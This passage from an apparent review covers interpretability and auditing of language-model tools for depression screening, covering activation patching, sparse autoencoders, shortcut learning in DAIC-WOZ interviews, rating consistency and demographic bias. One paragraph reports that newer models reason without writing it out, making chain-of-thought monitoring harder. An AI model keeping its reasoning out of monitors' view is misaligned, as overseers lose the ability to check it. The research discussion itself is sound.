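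For gender, patching and plain wording agree almost exactly. For race, the patched gap of 8.25 is nearly twice the stated gap of 4.3. The simplest of several possible explanations is the choice of prompts. The stated gap is within the spread of 5.8 around the patched one, so the single prompt may happen to produce a smaller gap, in which case the two results don't really disagree.

A more worrying possibility is that the model responds more carefully when the word "Black" appears than when it receives the same information without the word. Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which language models showed implicit biases that explicit questions did not reveal. If that happened here, an audit that only edited the text would underestimate the effect of race on patients whose notes suggest it without stating it.

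The patch might also exaggerate the gap. Its activations were doubled, and those for "Black" may carry other meanings of the word, including a dark mood, which could distort a test about depression. Repeating the test with "African American" as the source text would help rule out those other meanings as a cause. Incomplete patching is a less likely explanation. When prompted for the patient's race, OLMo named the intended one in 76% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 96% for gender, but a failed patch would normally shrink the gap. Running the same four prompts with the race stated, and with patches of different strengths, would do much to show which explanation is right.

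The experiment has other limits. OLMo-7B-Instruct dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, and Ahsan and colleagues warn that other models may represent patients differently. All the summaries came from women, so the "male" patients had women's medical histories. The researchers may also not have removed every gendered word, since a sample prompt in the paper still contains the phrase "year old woman". Nobody knew which patients were really at risk, so a gap between men and women could mean that the model overestimates women's risk, underestimates men's, or reflects the higher rate at which doctors diagnose depression in women.

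### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Probes and patches can test only for properties that somebody has thought of. If a suicide-risk tool is reacting to the style of a particular ward's notes, a researcher who tests for sex, race and age will not find out. A sparse autoencoder lets her look for features in the activations without choosing the properties in advance.

It is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's list of activations, $h$, from a small number of parts:

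$$\hat{h} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers, as long as $h$ and scaled to length 1, that defines one feature. The value $f_i$ is how active the feature is in the current text, and it is zero for most features. There are many more features than activations, so a model with 5,000 activations per token might get a dictionary of 50,000 features, with only a few dozen active at a time. Training adjusts the network to make

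$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features, which are often easier to name, but loses more of the original activations.

The features come out as unnamed numbers, so somebody has to read the passages that activate each one most and guess what they have in common. If a feature is strongest on "can't see the point" and "nothing will ever change", a psychiatrist might call it hopelessness. If it is also active on "another pointless meeting", that label overstates what the feature detects. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an article about medical uses, warns that doctors could label the same feature differently. One doctor might label a feature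 that responds to chest pain, troponin and a part of the heart tracing "myocardial infarction", and another might label it "unstable angina". Psychiatric labels would probably vary more, because psychiatry has no equivalent of troponin to base them on.

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the method to two classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. One was trained on an existing dataset in which some topics are rare. The other was trained on some of the same posts and on posts ChatGPT wrote to cover more topics. For each topic, they averaged the feature activations separately over posts about it and over unrelated posts, then measured the angle between the two averages. Immigration, family problems and financial crisis were more distinct in the second classifier.

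A developer could use this measure to find topics that the training data covers badly. But Ghanadian and colleagues measured how clearly the classifier represents a topic, not how much the topic influences its predictions. A classifier with a very clear feature for immigration might make no use of it, or might raise the risk score of everyone who mentions a visa. To find out, a researcher would have to switch the feature off or strengthen it and see how the score changes.

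Some medical work already combines the two steps. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, studies a model trained on sequences of coded events in hospital records. The model's features matched some known clinical syndromes. Patching also showed that changing certain features had measurable effects on later ones, which is stronger evidence than well-named features alone. A psychiatrist's free-text notes would be a harder test than coded events.

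Sparse autoencoders are also expensive, and researchers must train one for each layer they want to examine. The article on medical uses estimates that the computing costs roughly $1,000 to $4,000 for one autoencoder, and well over $10,000 for trying out different sizes and settings. Paying doctors to name the features adds to this. The article recommends treating the results as "post hoc auditing tools", because a sensible set of features does not show that a recommendation is correct or safe. For example, a tool's features for low mood, insomnia and guilt could all be active even though its assessment of the patient is wrong.

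### Progress by the end of 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts interact. That has proved difficult. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now prioritizes work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, according to its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

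Lindsey's reasons are relevant to tools that explain themselves in words. In the hint experiments described earlier, an auditor who read a model's chain of thought would usually have learned about the hint. Newer models may give auditors less to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, examining activations will become more important, even though a complete explanation now seems less likely.

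One of the more practical tools translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second has to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The second copy fails if the description leaves out too much, so training pushes the first to include real information. The descriptions included traits the model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor of a depression tool might read that the writer is probably an older woman, although the notes don't mention age or gender, and then use patching to test whether this changes the score.

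These sentences are better evidence about the model than the reasons it writes on request, because they come from its activations. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithfulness, so a description could still include things that are not in the activations. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

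Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding models from the inside. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If he is right, people can study individual neurons, the single units in a layer, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, tested this on a model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

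Comparison with random text is an easy test for psychiatric purposes, since a description such as "sadness" could pass it and still be useless for telling grief from depression. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods did. None of this work tested a tool that assesses patients, and it would be premature for a clinic to expect a full account of the internal processes behind each prediction. A developer can already answer narrower questions, such as whether a patient's inferred sex changes the score.

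### Who can look inside

All these methods require access to the model's activations, and patching also requires the ability to change them. Ahsan and colleagues followed up a finding that when GPT-4 invented patients with certain diseases, it made nearly all of them female. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4's activations, so the researchers studied OLMo instead, after checking that it had the same tendency. OLMo was a reasonable substitute, but two models can give similar answers for different reasons, so a hospital cannot infer what happens inside GPT-4 from what happens at layer 18 of OLMo.

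Clinics that buy tools built on closed models therefore cannot run these tests, nor can sellers that rent the model from another firm. They can still edit the text, and for gender this would have led to almost the same conclusion about OLMo as patching did. Editing is less informative when the cues are scattered through a note, because an auditor may not recognise them all. Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that language models can predict a patient's race from clinical notes even after researchers have removed every explicit mention of it.

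Building the tool on an open model solves the access problem if someone has the skills to use that access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their translator for several popular open models, which saves others from having to train their own. For closed models, a buyer could ask the provider to run a patching test on an agreed set of notes and report only the gaps between groups. The provider could keep its parameters secret, but the buyer would have to trust the reported results unless the provider let an independent auditor observe the test.

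## Checking whether a tool measures the condition

Even if an independent auditor establishes that a patient's inferred sex doesn't change a tool's score, the score could still measure something other than depression. Developers often answer such doubts by calling the tool reliable, but people use "reliable" for at least four properties, and a tool can have some without the others.

Consistency means that the tool gives the same answer when someone runs it again on the same text or rewords the instructions. A program that gave everyone a PHQ-8 score of 12 would be consistent. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about 80% of the people who get a probability of 80% should be depressed. In a clinic where 10% of people are depressed, a tool that gave everyone a probability of 10% would be calibrated but couldn't show who is depressed. Validity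 means that the score measures the condition itself. A tool that has all three properties at one hospital may still fail at another. External validation checks for this by testing the finished model on people from a setting that supplied none of its training data.

Validity takes the most work to establish. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, point out that researchers would never publish a questionnaire without several kinds of evidence for it, yet they often accept a language model because its output matches human labels. They also ask whether a model's scores are distinct from scores for unrelated conditions, and whether the model recognises the full range of ways people express a problem. A classifier for eating concerns can do well on a test set yet still miss the word "anorexia" if that word is rare in the set.

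| Property | How to test it | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat the run and reword the instructions | Clues to which words caused a change |
| Calibration | Compare predicted probabilities with outcomes | Almost nothing |
| Validity | Compare scores with diagnoses and with other conditions | Evidence that the model uses cues unrelated to the condition |
| Performance in a new setting | External validation | Early warning of cues that the new setting lacks |

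### Running the same test again

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, used three small open models to estimate anxiety and depression scores for 111 people in Scotland. The participants, whose median age was 62, had recorded a minute or two of speech about their daily lives during the Covid lockdown. Each model rated each transcript three times. On a measure of agreement across the three runs, where 1 is perfect, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.89 and 0.96, whether the transcript came from a person or a speech recognition program. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on the human transcripts. Its scores fell to 0.36 and 0.38 with the weakest speech recognition program, which got about one word in ten wrong.

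Gemma was the most consistent of the three, giving nearly the same answer every time, but its scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with the participants' own questionnaires about how they felt.

The models also had to cite keywords from the transcript. Phi-4 and Gemma rarely invented any, and their scores agreed closely, with correlations up to 0.87. The keywords agreed far less, with overlaps between models of 0.07 to 0.25. Two models that each cite ten keywords and share three would have an overlap of 0.18. Different lists could both be right if a transcript contains many signs of distress. But a clinician who reads one list as "the reason for the score" would have seen a different reason from another model with much the same score.

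One keyword, "erm", did suggest a problem. The models often cited it as a sign of anxiety, probably because the prompt had told them to look for hesitation. Loweimi and colleagues think Phi-4 gave it too much weight, because older people may hesitate for other reasons. Phi-4's anxiety scores became slightly more accurate with the weakest speech recognition program, which tends to drop such sounds. Their correlation with the questionnaire rose from 0.47 to 0.50. However, it fell to 0.43 with the best program, which also drops them, so this evidence is weak. Deleting every "erm" from the human transcripts and running Phi-4 again would be a more direct test.

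Changing a tool's instructions can affect its results much more than running the same instructions again. In 2023, Ji and colleagues called for audits because small changes to a prompt altered predictions. Lin (2026) tested this on a far larger scale in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combining 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 versions of a depression rater. Each version scored the same 189 interviews. Differences between the participants accounted for 10.5% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for 30.0%.

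Some of the changes had no clinical meaning. When the answer "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically moved by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Versions that ranked people about equally well could also flag very different numbers of them. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of whom scored above the PHQ-8 threshold, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

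Lin also tested whether a model's eight symptom ratings agree with one another, a check developers like because it needs no diagnoses. The ratings usually agreed, but among the versions that rated each symptom separately, the level of agreement had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). If a model misjudges someone's overall condition, the same error can affect all eight ratings. Agreement between differently worded prompts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.71), but choosing versions by this measure worked no better than using a plain default prompt.

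An explanation would not have helped much with Qwen and Mistral, because two models can respond to the same words and still use different cut-offs. Lin did improve the results with local data, using questionnaires from 40 participants to reset the cut-offs. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Disagreement between versions fell from 40% of people to 20%, so for one person in five the result still depended on which version the clinic used. The models in this study had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the best current models may be more consistent. The larger models did rank people better, but the number of people they flagged still varied widely with the setup.

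### What the interviewer's questions gave away

Lin's 189 interviews come from DAIC-WOZ, the best-known corpus for detecting depression from conversation and part of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. An animated character called Ellie asks the questions. A person in another room controls her by choosing from 191 set phrases, a setup known as "Wizard of Oz" (the WOZ in the corpus's name). Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, and the labels come from their answers.

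Many models read both sides of these conversations, and they have tended to score higher than models that read only the participant's side. Their developers attributed this to useful context in the interviewer's questions. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that the questions were revealing the correct answer.

To find out, Burdisso and colleagues trained two kinds of model, with one version of each using only the participant's words and another using only Ellie's. The first kind was Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process long texts. The second was a graph convolutional network, which links interviews to the words in them and gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. The researchers calculated F1 separately for depressed and non-depressed people and averaged the two scores.

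| Model | Ellie's words only | Participant's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Longformer | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models could therefore identify depressed people without using anything they had said. Burdisso and colleagues combined the two graph networks, flagging only people whom both had flagged. F1 reached 0.90, a record for text-only models that might have looked like progress without the comparison.

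To help locate the problem, Burdisso and colleagues used the graph network's word probabilities to plot where the words it associated with depression appeared in each interview. These were scattered across the whole conversation for the version that read participants' words, but for the version that read Ellie's, they formed a narrow band shortly after the midpoint, where she asks about past mental health problems.

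In one printed example, Ellie asks "have you been diagnosed with depression", and the model ignores the question, presumably because she asks it of people in both groups. It relies instead on four nearby questions, including how long ago the person was diagnosed, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. Ellie asks these only after a yes, so her side of the conversation is enough to reveal the person's answer.

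The map came from the graph network, so it might not have applied to Longformer. Burdisso and colleagues checked by training the Ellie-only Longformer separately on the first and second halves of each interview. The second half gave an F1 of 0.84, the same as the full interview, and the first half gave 0.60. The difference was much smaller for participants' words, where the halves gave 0.73 and 0.67.

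The PHQ-8 label covers only the past two weeks. Past treatment can be a good predictor of depression, and clinicians ask about it for that reason, but a tool that has mainly learned to recognise a history of treatment will tend to miss people in their first episode and flag people who have recovered. It also adds nothing for a clinic that can ask about past treatment directly. Some of its apparent accuracy may come from the hidden operator, who could ask more questions when someone seemed depressed.

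The evaluation set held only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The published scores imply that the graph network made four mistakes with Ellie's words and five with the participants', so the difference between 0.88 and 0.85 is one person. Longformer made five mistakes with Ellie's words and nine with the participants'. The sample is too small to show that Ellie's words predict depression better than the participants' own, but even similar scores are a problem, because a model that sees only the questions should have done much worse.

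### Three corpora and a mixed result

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (March 2026) and added two corpora. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with 86 interviews in which Ellie runs automatically, for a total of 275. ANDROIDS is an Italian corpus of interviews with 116 people, 64 of them diagnosed with depression by a clinician. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table again gives average F1. The team also used the "development" data to choose the best setup for each model, which inflates the development scores. They did not use the test data for that choice.

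| Data | Model | Interviewer's words only | Participant's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, development | Longformer | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| ANDROIDS, development | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Longformer | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Graph network | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| E-DAIC, development | Longformer | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| E-DAIC, development | Graph network | 0.74 | 0.70 |
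| DAIC-WOZ, test | Longformer | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Graph network | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| E-DAIC, test | Longformer | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The Italian result is the most striking, since Longformer was almost never wrong when it read only the interviewer's words. But on the DAIC-WOZ test set, Longformer did much better with the participants' words (0.68) than with the interviewer's (0.53). Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that takes context into account may be less prone to the shortcut. The difference could also be due to chance, since that test set has only 47 people. Retraining can also change the scores a lot: the Ellie-only Longformer scored 0.84 on the DAIC-WOZ development data in 2024 and 0.73 on the same 35 interviews in 2026. On the E-DAIC test set, Watawana and colleagues conclude that both models did at least as well with the interviewer's words as with the participants'.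 But for depressed people alone, the graph network's F1 was 0.33 with the interviewer's words and 0.47 with the participants'.

Keyword maps again showed narrow bands for the interviewer's words. In E-DAIC, the bands fell on questions about coping and therapy, much as in DAIC-WOZ. In the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, they fell on questions about family, work and how the person had spent the past week. It isn't obvious why such ordinary questions would separate patients from controls. Interviewers may have spoken differently to people they took to be patients. Transcription errors could also be responsible, because speech recognition software transcribed the interviewer in both datasets. One printed E-DAIC excerpt has the interviewer say "Thanks for watching!", which the software almost certainly inserted in error. If such errors are more common in one group's recordings, a model could learn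 those too. The map shows where to look in the Italian data, but nobody has yet run the equivalent of the half-interview test there.

Two later studies help show how much the interviewer's words matter. Lin gave language models only Ellie's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews and found a median AUROC of 0.59, not far above chance. These models had never trained on the corpus's labels, so they could not have learned from them which follow-up questions go with a high score. The shortcut therefore seems to come mostly from training on the corpus. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, estimated PHQ-8 totals from E-DAIC more accurately after removing the interviewer's speech. With text alone, the average error fell from 3.76 points to 3.36 on the 24-point scale. Nobody has checked how accurately their software separated the two speakers, but the result suggests that developers can leave out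 the interviewer's words without losing accuracy.

Tang and colleagues also found a shortcut that no list of words could have revealed. Programs often pad short interviews with zeros to make all inputs the same length. Unless a developer hides the padding, it gives a model information about how long the interview was. On E-DAIC, the number of times a participant spoke weakly predicts depression, with an agreement of 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models that used only the audio reached about 0.2 with the padding visible and 0.002 with it hidden. Some published claims about detecting depression from the voice may therefore rest partly on the length of the interview. Tang and colleagues exposed the shortcut by comparing the models with a formula that used only length.

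### Would testing elsewhere have been enough?

People who put validation first, as Ghassemi and colleagues do, could argue that none of these maps was necessary. If a developer had tested the Ellie-only model on conversations between patients and family doctors, it would have failed, and everyone would have known not to use it. This argument is correct but incomplete. The comparison that first exposed the problem also required no explanation of any prediction, only training models on different speakers.

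Outside data often contain the same shortcut as the original data. Clinicians and researchers use semi-structured interviews so that everyone gets similar questions. If a second hospital uses the same interview, "Do you still go to therapy now?" will follow a yes there as well. The model could then pass external validation while still relying on the shortcut, and fail only when a clinic changed the interview or let patients talk freely.

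This reply is plausible, but the two interviewer studies did not test it directly. Watawana and colleagues trained and tested their models within each corpus, so they showed that similar shortcuts exist in several corpora, but not that a model trained on one corpus uses the same shortcut on another. E-DAIC is also a weak second setting because it contains the DAIC-WOZ interviews and comes from the same laboratory. A fairer experiment would train the Ellie-only model on DAIC-WOZ, then test it on the 86 newer interviews and on interviews with a different script. If the model did well on the first test and poorly on the second, that would show that the shared format had hidden the problem.

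External data can reveal other faults that an explanation would miss. Lin calculated how much each version overestimated people's scores in DAIC-WOZ, then subtracted that amount from its scores for the 86 newer interviews. The typical share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, but 34% had scored above the PHQ-8 threshold. The correction was too large even though the laboratory and the questions were the same, and nobody could have predicted this from a list of influential words.

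When a tool fails elsewhere, developers can't tell why from the failure alone. New patients might be older, the speech recognition might be worse, or the interviewer might ask different questions. Burdisso and colleagues' map narrows the cause down to one part of the interview, and a developer with the map can remove Ellie's words before paying for a study in another hospital. This is less useful than proving that a tool works, but it could save a good deal of money.

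### From finding a shortcut to removing it

Before removing a suspicious cue, a developer needs to know that the model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example from a general language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions, but a model trained on the data might still not use it. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had a language model rewrite examples to remove each suspected pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six.

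The same check can prevent unnecessary training. By this test, models that judge whether a text is positive or negative used none of the suspected patterns, and training them against those patterns brought no improvement.

Some shortcuts look plausible. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, found that mentions of alcohol or smoking in clinical notes could lead language models to report drug use where there was none. A clinician who saw "smokes 20 a day" highlighted might think it a sensible reason for the model's answer. Developers also sometimes hide cues that look odd. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes a list of influential words from LIME, a method similar to Kernel SHAP, that included underscores, numbers and words like "and". Filtering these out left medical terms such as "pain" and "blood". This made the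 list easier to read, but if the model was responding to underscores, it also removed the evidence of that.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to help choose which words to mask in a model's training data. Their study was in spine surgery, not psychiatry. A BERT-type model used notes written on the day of the operation to predict which of 1,956 patients would go home the next day. Some notes contained phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the model could simply repeat the surgical team's plan. Cho and colleagues trained a first model, used SHAP to find the words that most influenced its predictions, and masked those that were also on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "dc" and "home". They then trained a second model on the masked notes and tested both models on unaltered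 notes.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient went home and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

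The second model ranked patients slightly less well and missed more of those who went home, but its probabilities were closer to what happened. A small loss of accuracy is expected after removing a real shortcut. However, Cho and colleagues did not try masking the same number of random words, so the improvement in the probabilities may have little to do with which words SHAP identified. Also, because the team used a prepared list, SHAP could confirm only suspicions they already had.

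Whether "home tomorrow" counts as a shortcut depends on what the tool is for. A program that collects surgeons' plans from their notes might be useful to a bed manager, but a surgeon would learn nothing from it. The same is true of psychiatric notes. A note containing "start sertraline, review in two weeks" already includes a clinician's conclusion, so a tool that flags depression on that basis may be useful for counting cases but can't help find the ones clinicians have missed.

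Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, remove shortcuts from the activations instead of the text. Their method, CAST, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on a clinical language model. Another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most and judges whether it reflects something medical or an artifact of the paperwork, such as a template or a separator line. It does this three times, and CAST suppresses a feature only if all three verdicts agree that it is an artifact and has nothing to do with the outcome. If $A$ is the set of these features, the later layers receive

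$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in A} f_i d_i$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $d_i$ is its list of numbers. The rest of $h$ passes through unchanged, and the later layers learn the task without the artifacts.

Mu and Chen tested CAST on nearly 50,000 notes from intensive care patients, using them to predict who would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. In one version of the model, AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. They also ran the kind of control that the discharge study lacked, and it showed that the choice of features mattered. Suppressing artifact features improved predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

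The advantage over simpler methods is less clear. Deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave an AUROC of 0.855 in the same version, almost as good as CAST, although deletion did worse in some others. With a different language model, CAST left AUROC about the same or slightly lower but improved F1. More importantly, all the notes came from one hospital. Mu and Chen want to remove cues that fail when a model moves to another hospital, but they have not yet tested CAST at a second hospital. If the artifacts had been good predictors at the first hospital, removing them should have reduced accuracy there, as it did in the discharge study. The improvement suggests that many were noise. Clinicians have not checked the feature labels either, and some paperwork may carry real information. In psychiatry, a compulsory admission form is a template, but it contains a lot of information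 about the patient.

### Checks to combine

When a clinic is considering a tool that estimates depression from recorded first appointments, the evaluator should first fix the exact version of the language model, its instructions, the cut-off and the speech recognition. In Lin's study, running the same Qwen model in compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions. The evaluator can then run the tool several times on the same recordings, reword the instructions and reverse the order of the answers. If many people's results change, there is little point in asking for explanations of them.

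The evaluator can next run some simple comparisons, which take little effort, to see how well depression can be predicted from the clinician's words alone, the length of the appointment, or a single question about past treatment. If any of these is nearly as accurate as the tool, the tool may be doing little more. The evaluator should also test the tool on people with similar conditions. Lin's raters tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder about as closely as depression, but the participants' own scores for the two conditions were so strongly correlated (0.84) that the corpus could not show which one the raters were measuring. To find out which condition a tool measures, the clinic would need some patients who have one and not the other.

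Explanations are most useful at this stage, when the evaluator wants to know what the simple comparisons have missed. She should look at word attributions or sparse autoencoder features, including the odd ones, across hundreds of appointments and check where in the conversation they fall. She should then test any suspicious cue by editing the transcripts. If removing the clinician's follow-up questions lowers the scores, for example, the tool depends on them, and the developer should retrain it without them.

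None of this replaces a study of the clinic's own patients. Lin's results suggest that a clinic can set a reasonable cut-off using a few dozen patients with known results, but it then has to measure the tool's performance at that cut-off in a different, larger group. Clinicians' diagnoses would be better labels than scores from another questionnaire, especially if the clinicians haven't seen the tool's output. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) argues that evaluators should also consider equity, social context and users' experience, which accuracy figures don't measure.

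## Finding and correcting bias

A tool can do well on a clinic's patients overall and still fail one group of them. Subgroup bias is a systematic difference in a tool's errors or outputs between groups of people that their condition does not justify. Developers can detect many of these differences by comparing results across groups, without explaining the model. Explanations become useful afterwards, for finding the cause of a difference.

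### Where bias comes from

Some groups barely appear in the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports 21 white, nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression in DAIC-WOZ. Three interviews are too few to teach a model much about how depressed Hispanic people talk, or to test it properly on that group. Most papers don't report such counts.

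The labels can be biased too, because clinicians don't diagnose everyone equally well. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li et al., 2026) cites evidence that clinicians diagnose depression more often in women than in men with the same symptoms. It also cites a clinic where, among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, African American patients were more likely than white patients to screen positive for fairly severe depression, which suggests that clinicians had overlooked it. A tool trained on such diagnoses learns the clinicians' biases. If its developers then test it against diagnoses from the same clinicians, the test will count the mistakes it repeats as correct answers.

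Labels taken from routine records are more accurate for some groups than for others. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* examined how well diagnosis codes and presenting complaints identify children's emergency visits for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AUROC was 0.90 for girls aged 6 to 12. For boys of the same age, it was 0.75 for Black boys and 0.68 for Hispanic boys, although both estimates are imprecise.

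Clinicians also write differently about different patients. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) studied hospital notes with no explicit mention of race. The word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients, and "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of white patients. Some of these uses weren't judgements of the patient's character, since "difficult stick" means that drawing blood was hard. But models trained on these notes made different treatment recommendations for Black and white patients.

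Finally, a language model's earlier training leaves it with associations that can be hard to predict. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) put patients from different demographic groups into the same clinical sentences and recorded which words a medical version of BERT predicted. Of 32 statistically significant associations, 21 contradicted the word frequencies in the model's training notes. The model associated "agitated" less with Black patients and more with Hispanic men, so developers cannot assume that it treats all minority patients alike.

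### Signs of depression that held only for white users

People also differ in how they put distress into words. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white, with similar ages and genders in each half. The participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found the same among their white participants, but their Black participants used these words about equally often however depressed they were. They also identified 23 topics, or groups of related words, that expressed negative emotions and were linked to depression across the whole sample. For five of these topics, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, the link held only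 for white participants.

They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores, using posts from one group at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in people's scores, while a correlation of 0.13 means less than 2%. Training on Black people's posts didn't help at all, which suggests that a lack of Black people in the training data wasn't the only problem. Models that used BERT's activations instead of word counts and topics showed a similar pattern.

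A clinician looking at word attributions would probably not have noticed this problem. Suppose a tool raises a Black woman's depression score because she often writes "I". SHAP could report this faithfully, and the highlighted words would match the published research on depression, but in her case the word is weak evidence of depression. The Black participants also used "I" more often overall, so a tool that relied on it might overestimate depression in Black users who are well.

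Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they had not measured, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024) and Wang (2024), replying in the same journal, both thought the first suggestion premature. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas argued that people who face prejudice have extra reason to keep mental illness out of public Facebook posts, and that private messages or therapy sessions might give a different result. In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang objected that the researchers had used BERT without fine-tuning it and had not reported the sizes of their training and test sets.

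Wang also found it odd that the model trained on Black participants' posts worked better on white participants. This could happen if both groups' posts contained some of the same signals, but the signals were fainter in the Black participants' posts. The model could have learned them there and then detected them more easily in the white participants' posts. Without the missing details, though, it is hard to rule out a flaw in the experiment.

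No direct replication seems to have appeared since. An August 2026 paper, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, still describes the finding as emerging evidence. Studies of other data have found smaller differences. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025) tested a model that combines people's words with the sound of their voices, and reports AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85 across all major subgroups. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) found similar performance across ethnic groups, except that it was lower for Hispanic people. The 2025 result fits both De Freitas's view that the setting matters and Rai and colleagues' suggestion about tone of voice.

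### Comparing groups first

A tool can have similar AUROCs in two groups and still detect depression less well in one of them. Suppose it detects 160 of 200 depressed people in the first group and 100 of 200 in the second. Its sensitivity is 65% overall, but 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. The AUROC could still be the same in both groups because it measures only how well the tool ranks people within a group. If everyone in the second group scores somewhat lower, their ranking stays the same, but fewer of the depressed members will pass a shared threshold.

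A model can be similarly accurate in two languages but make different errors in each. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated the severity of depression in matching English and Chinese posts. GPT-4o was similarly accurate in English and Chinese (45% and 43%), but the models were less likely to choose the higher severity levels when prompted in Chinese. A service that compared only accuracy could miss that its Chinese-speaking users were less likely to get an urgent response.

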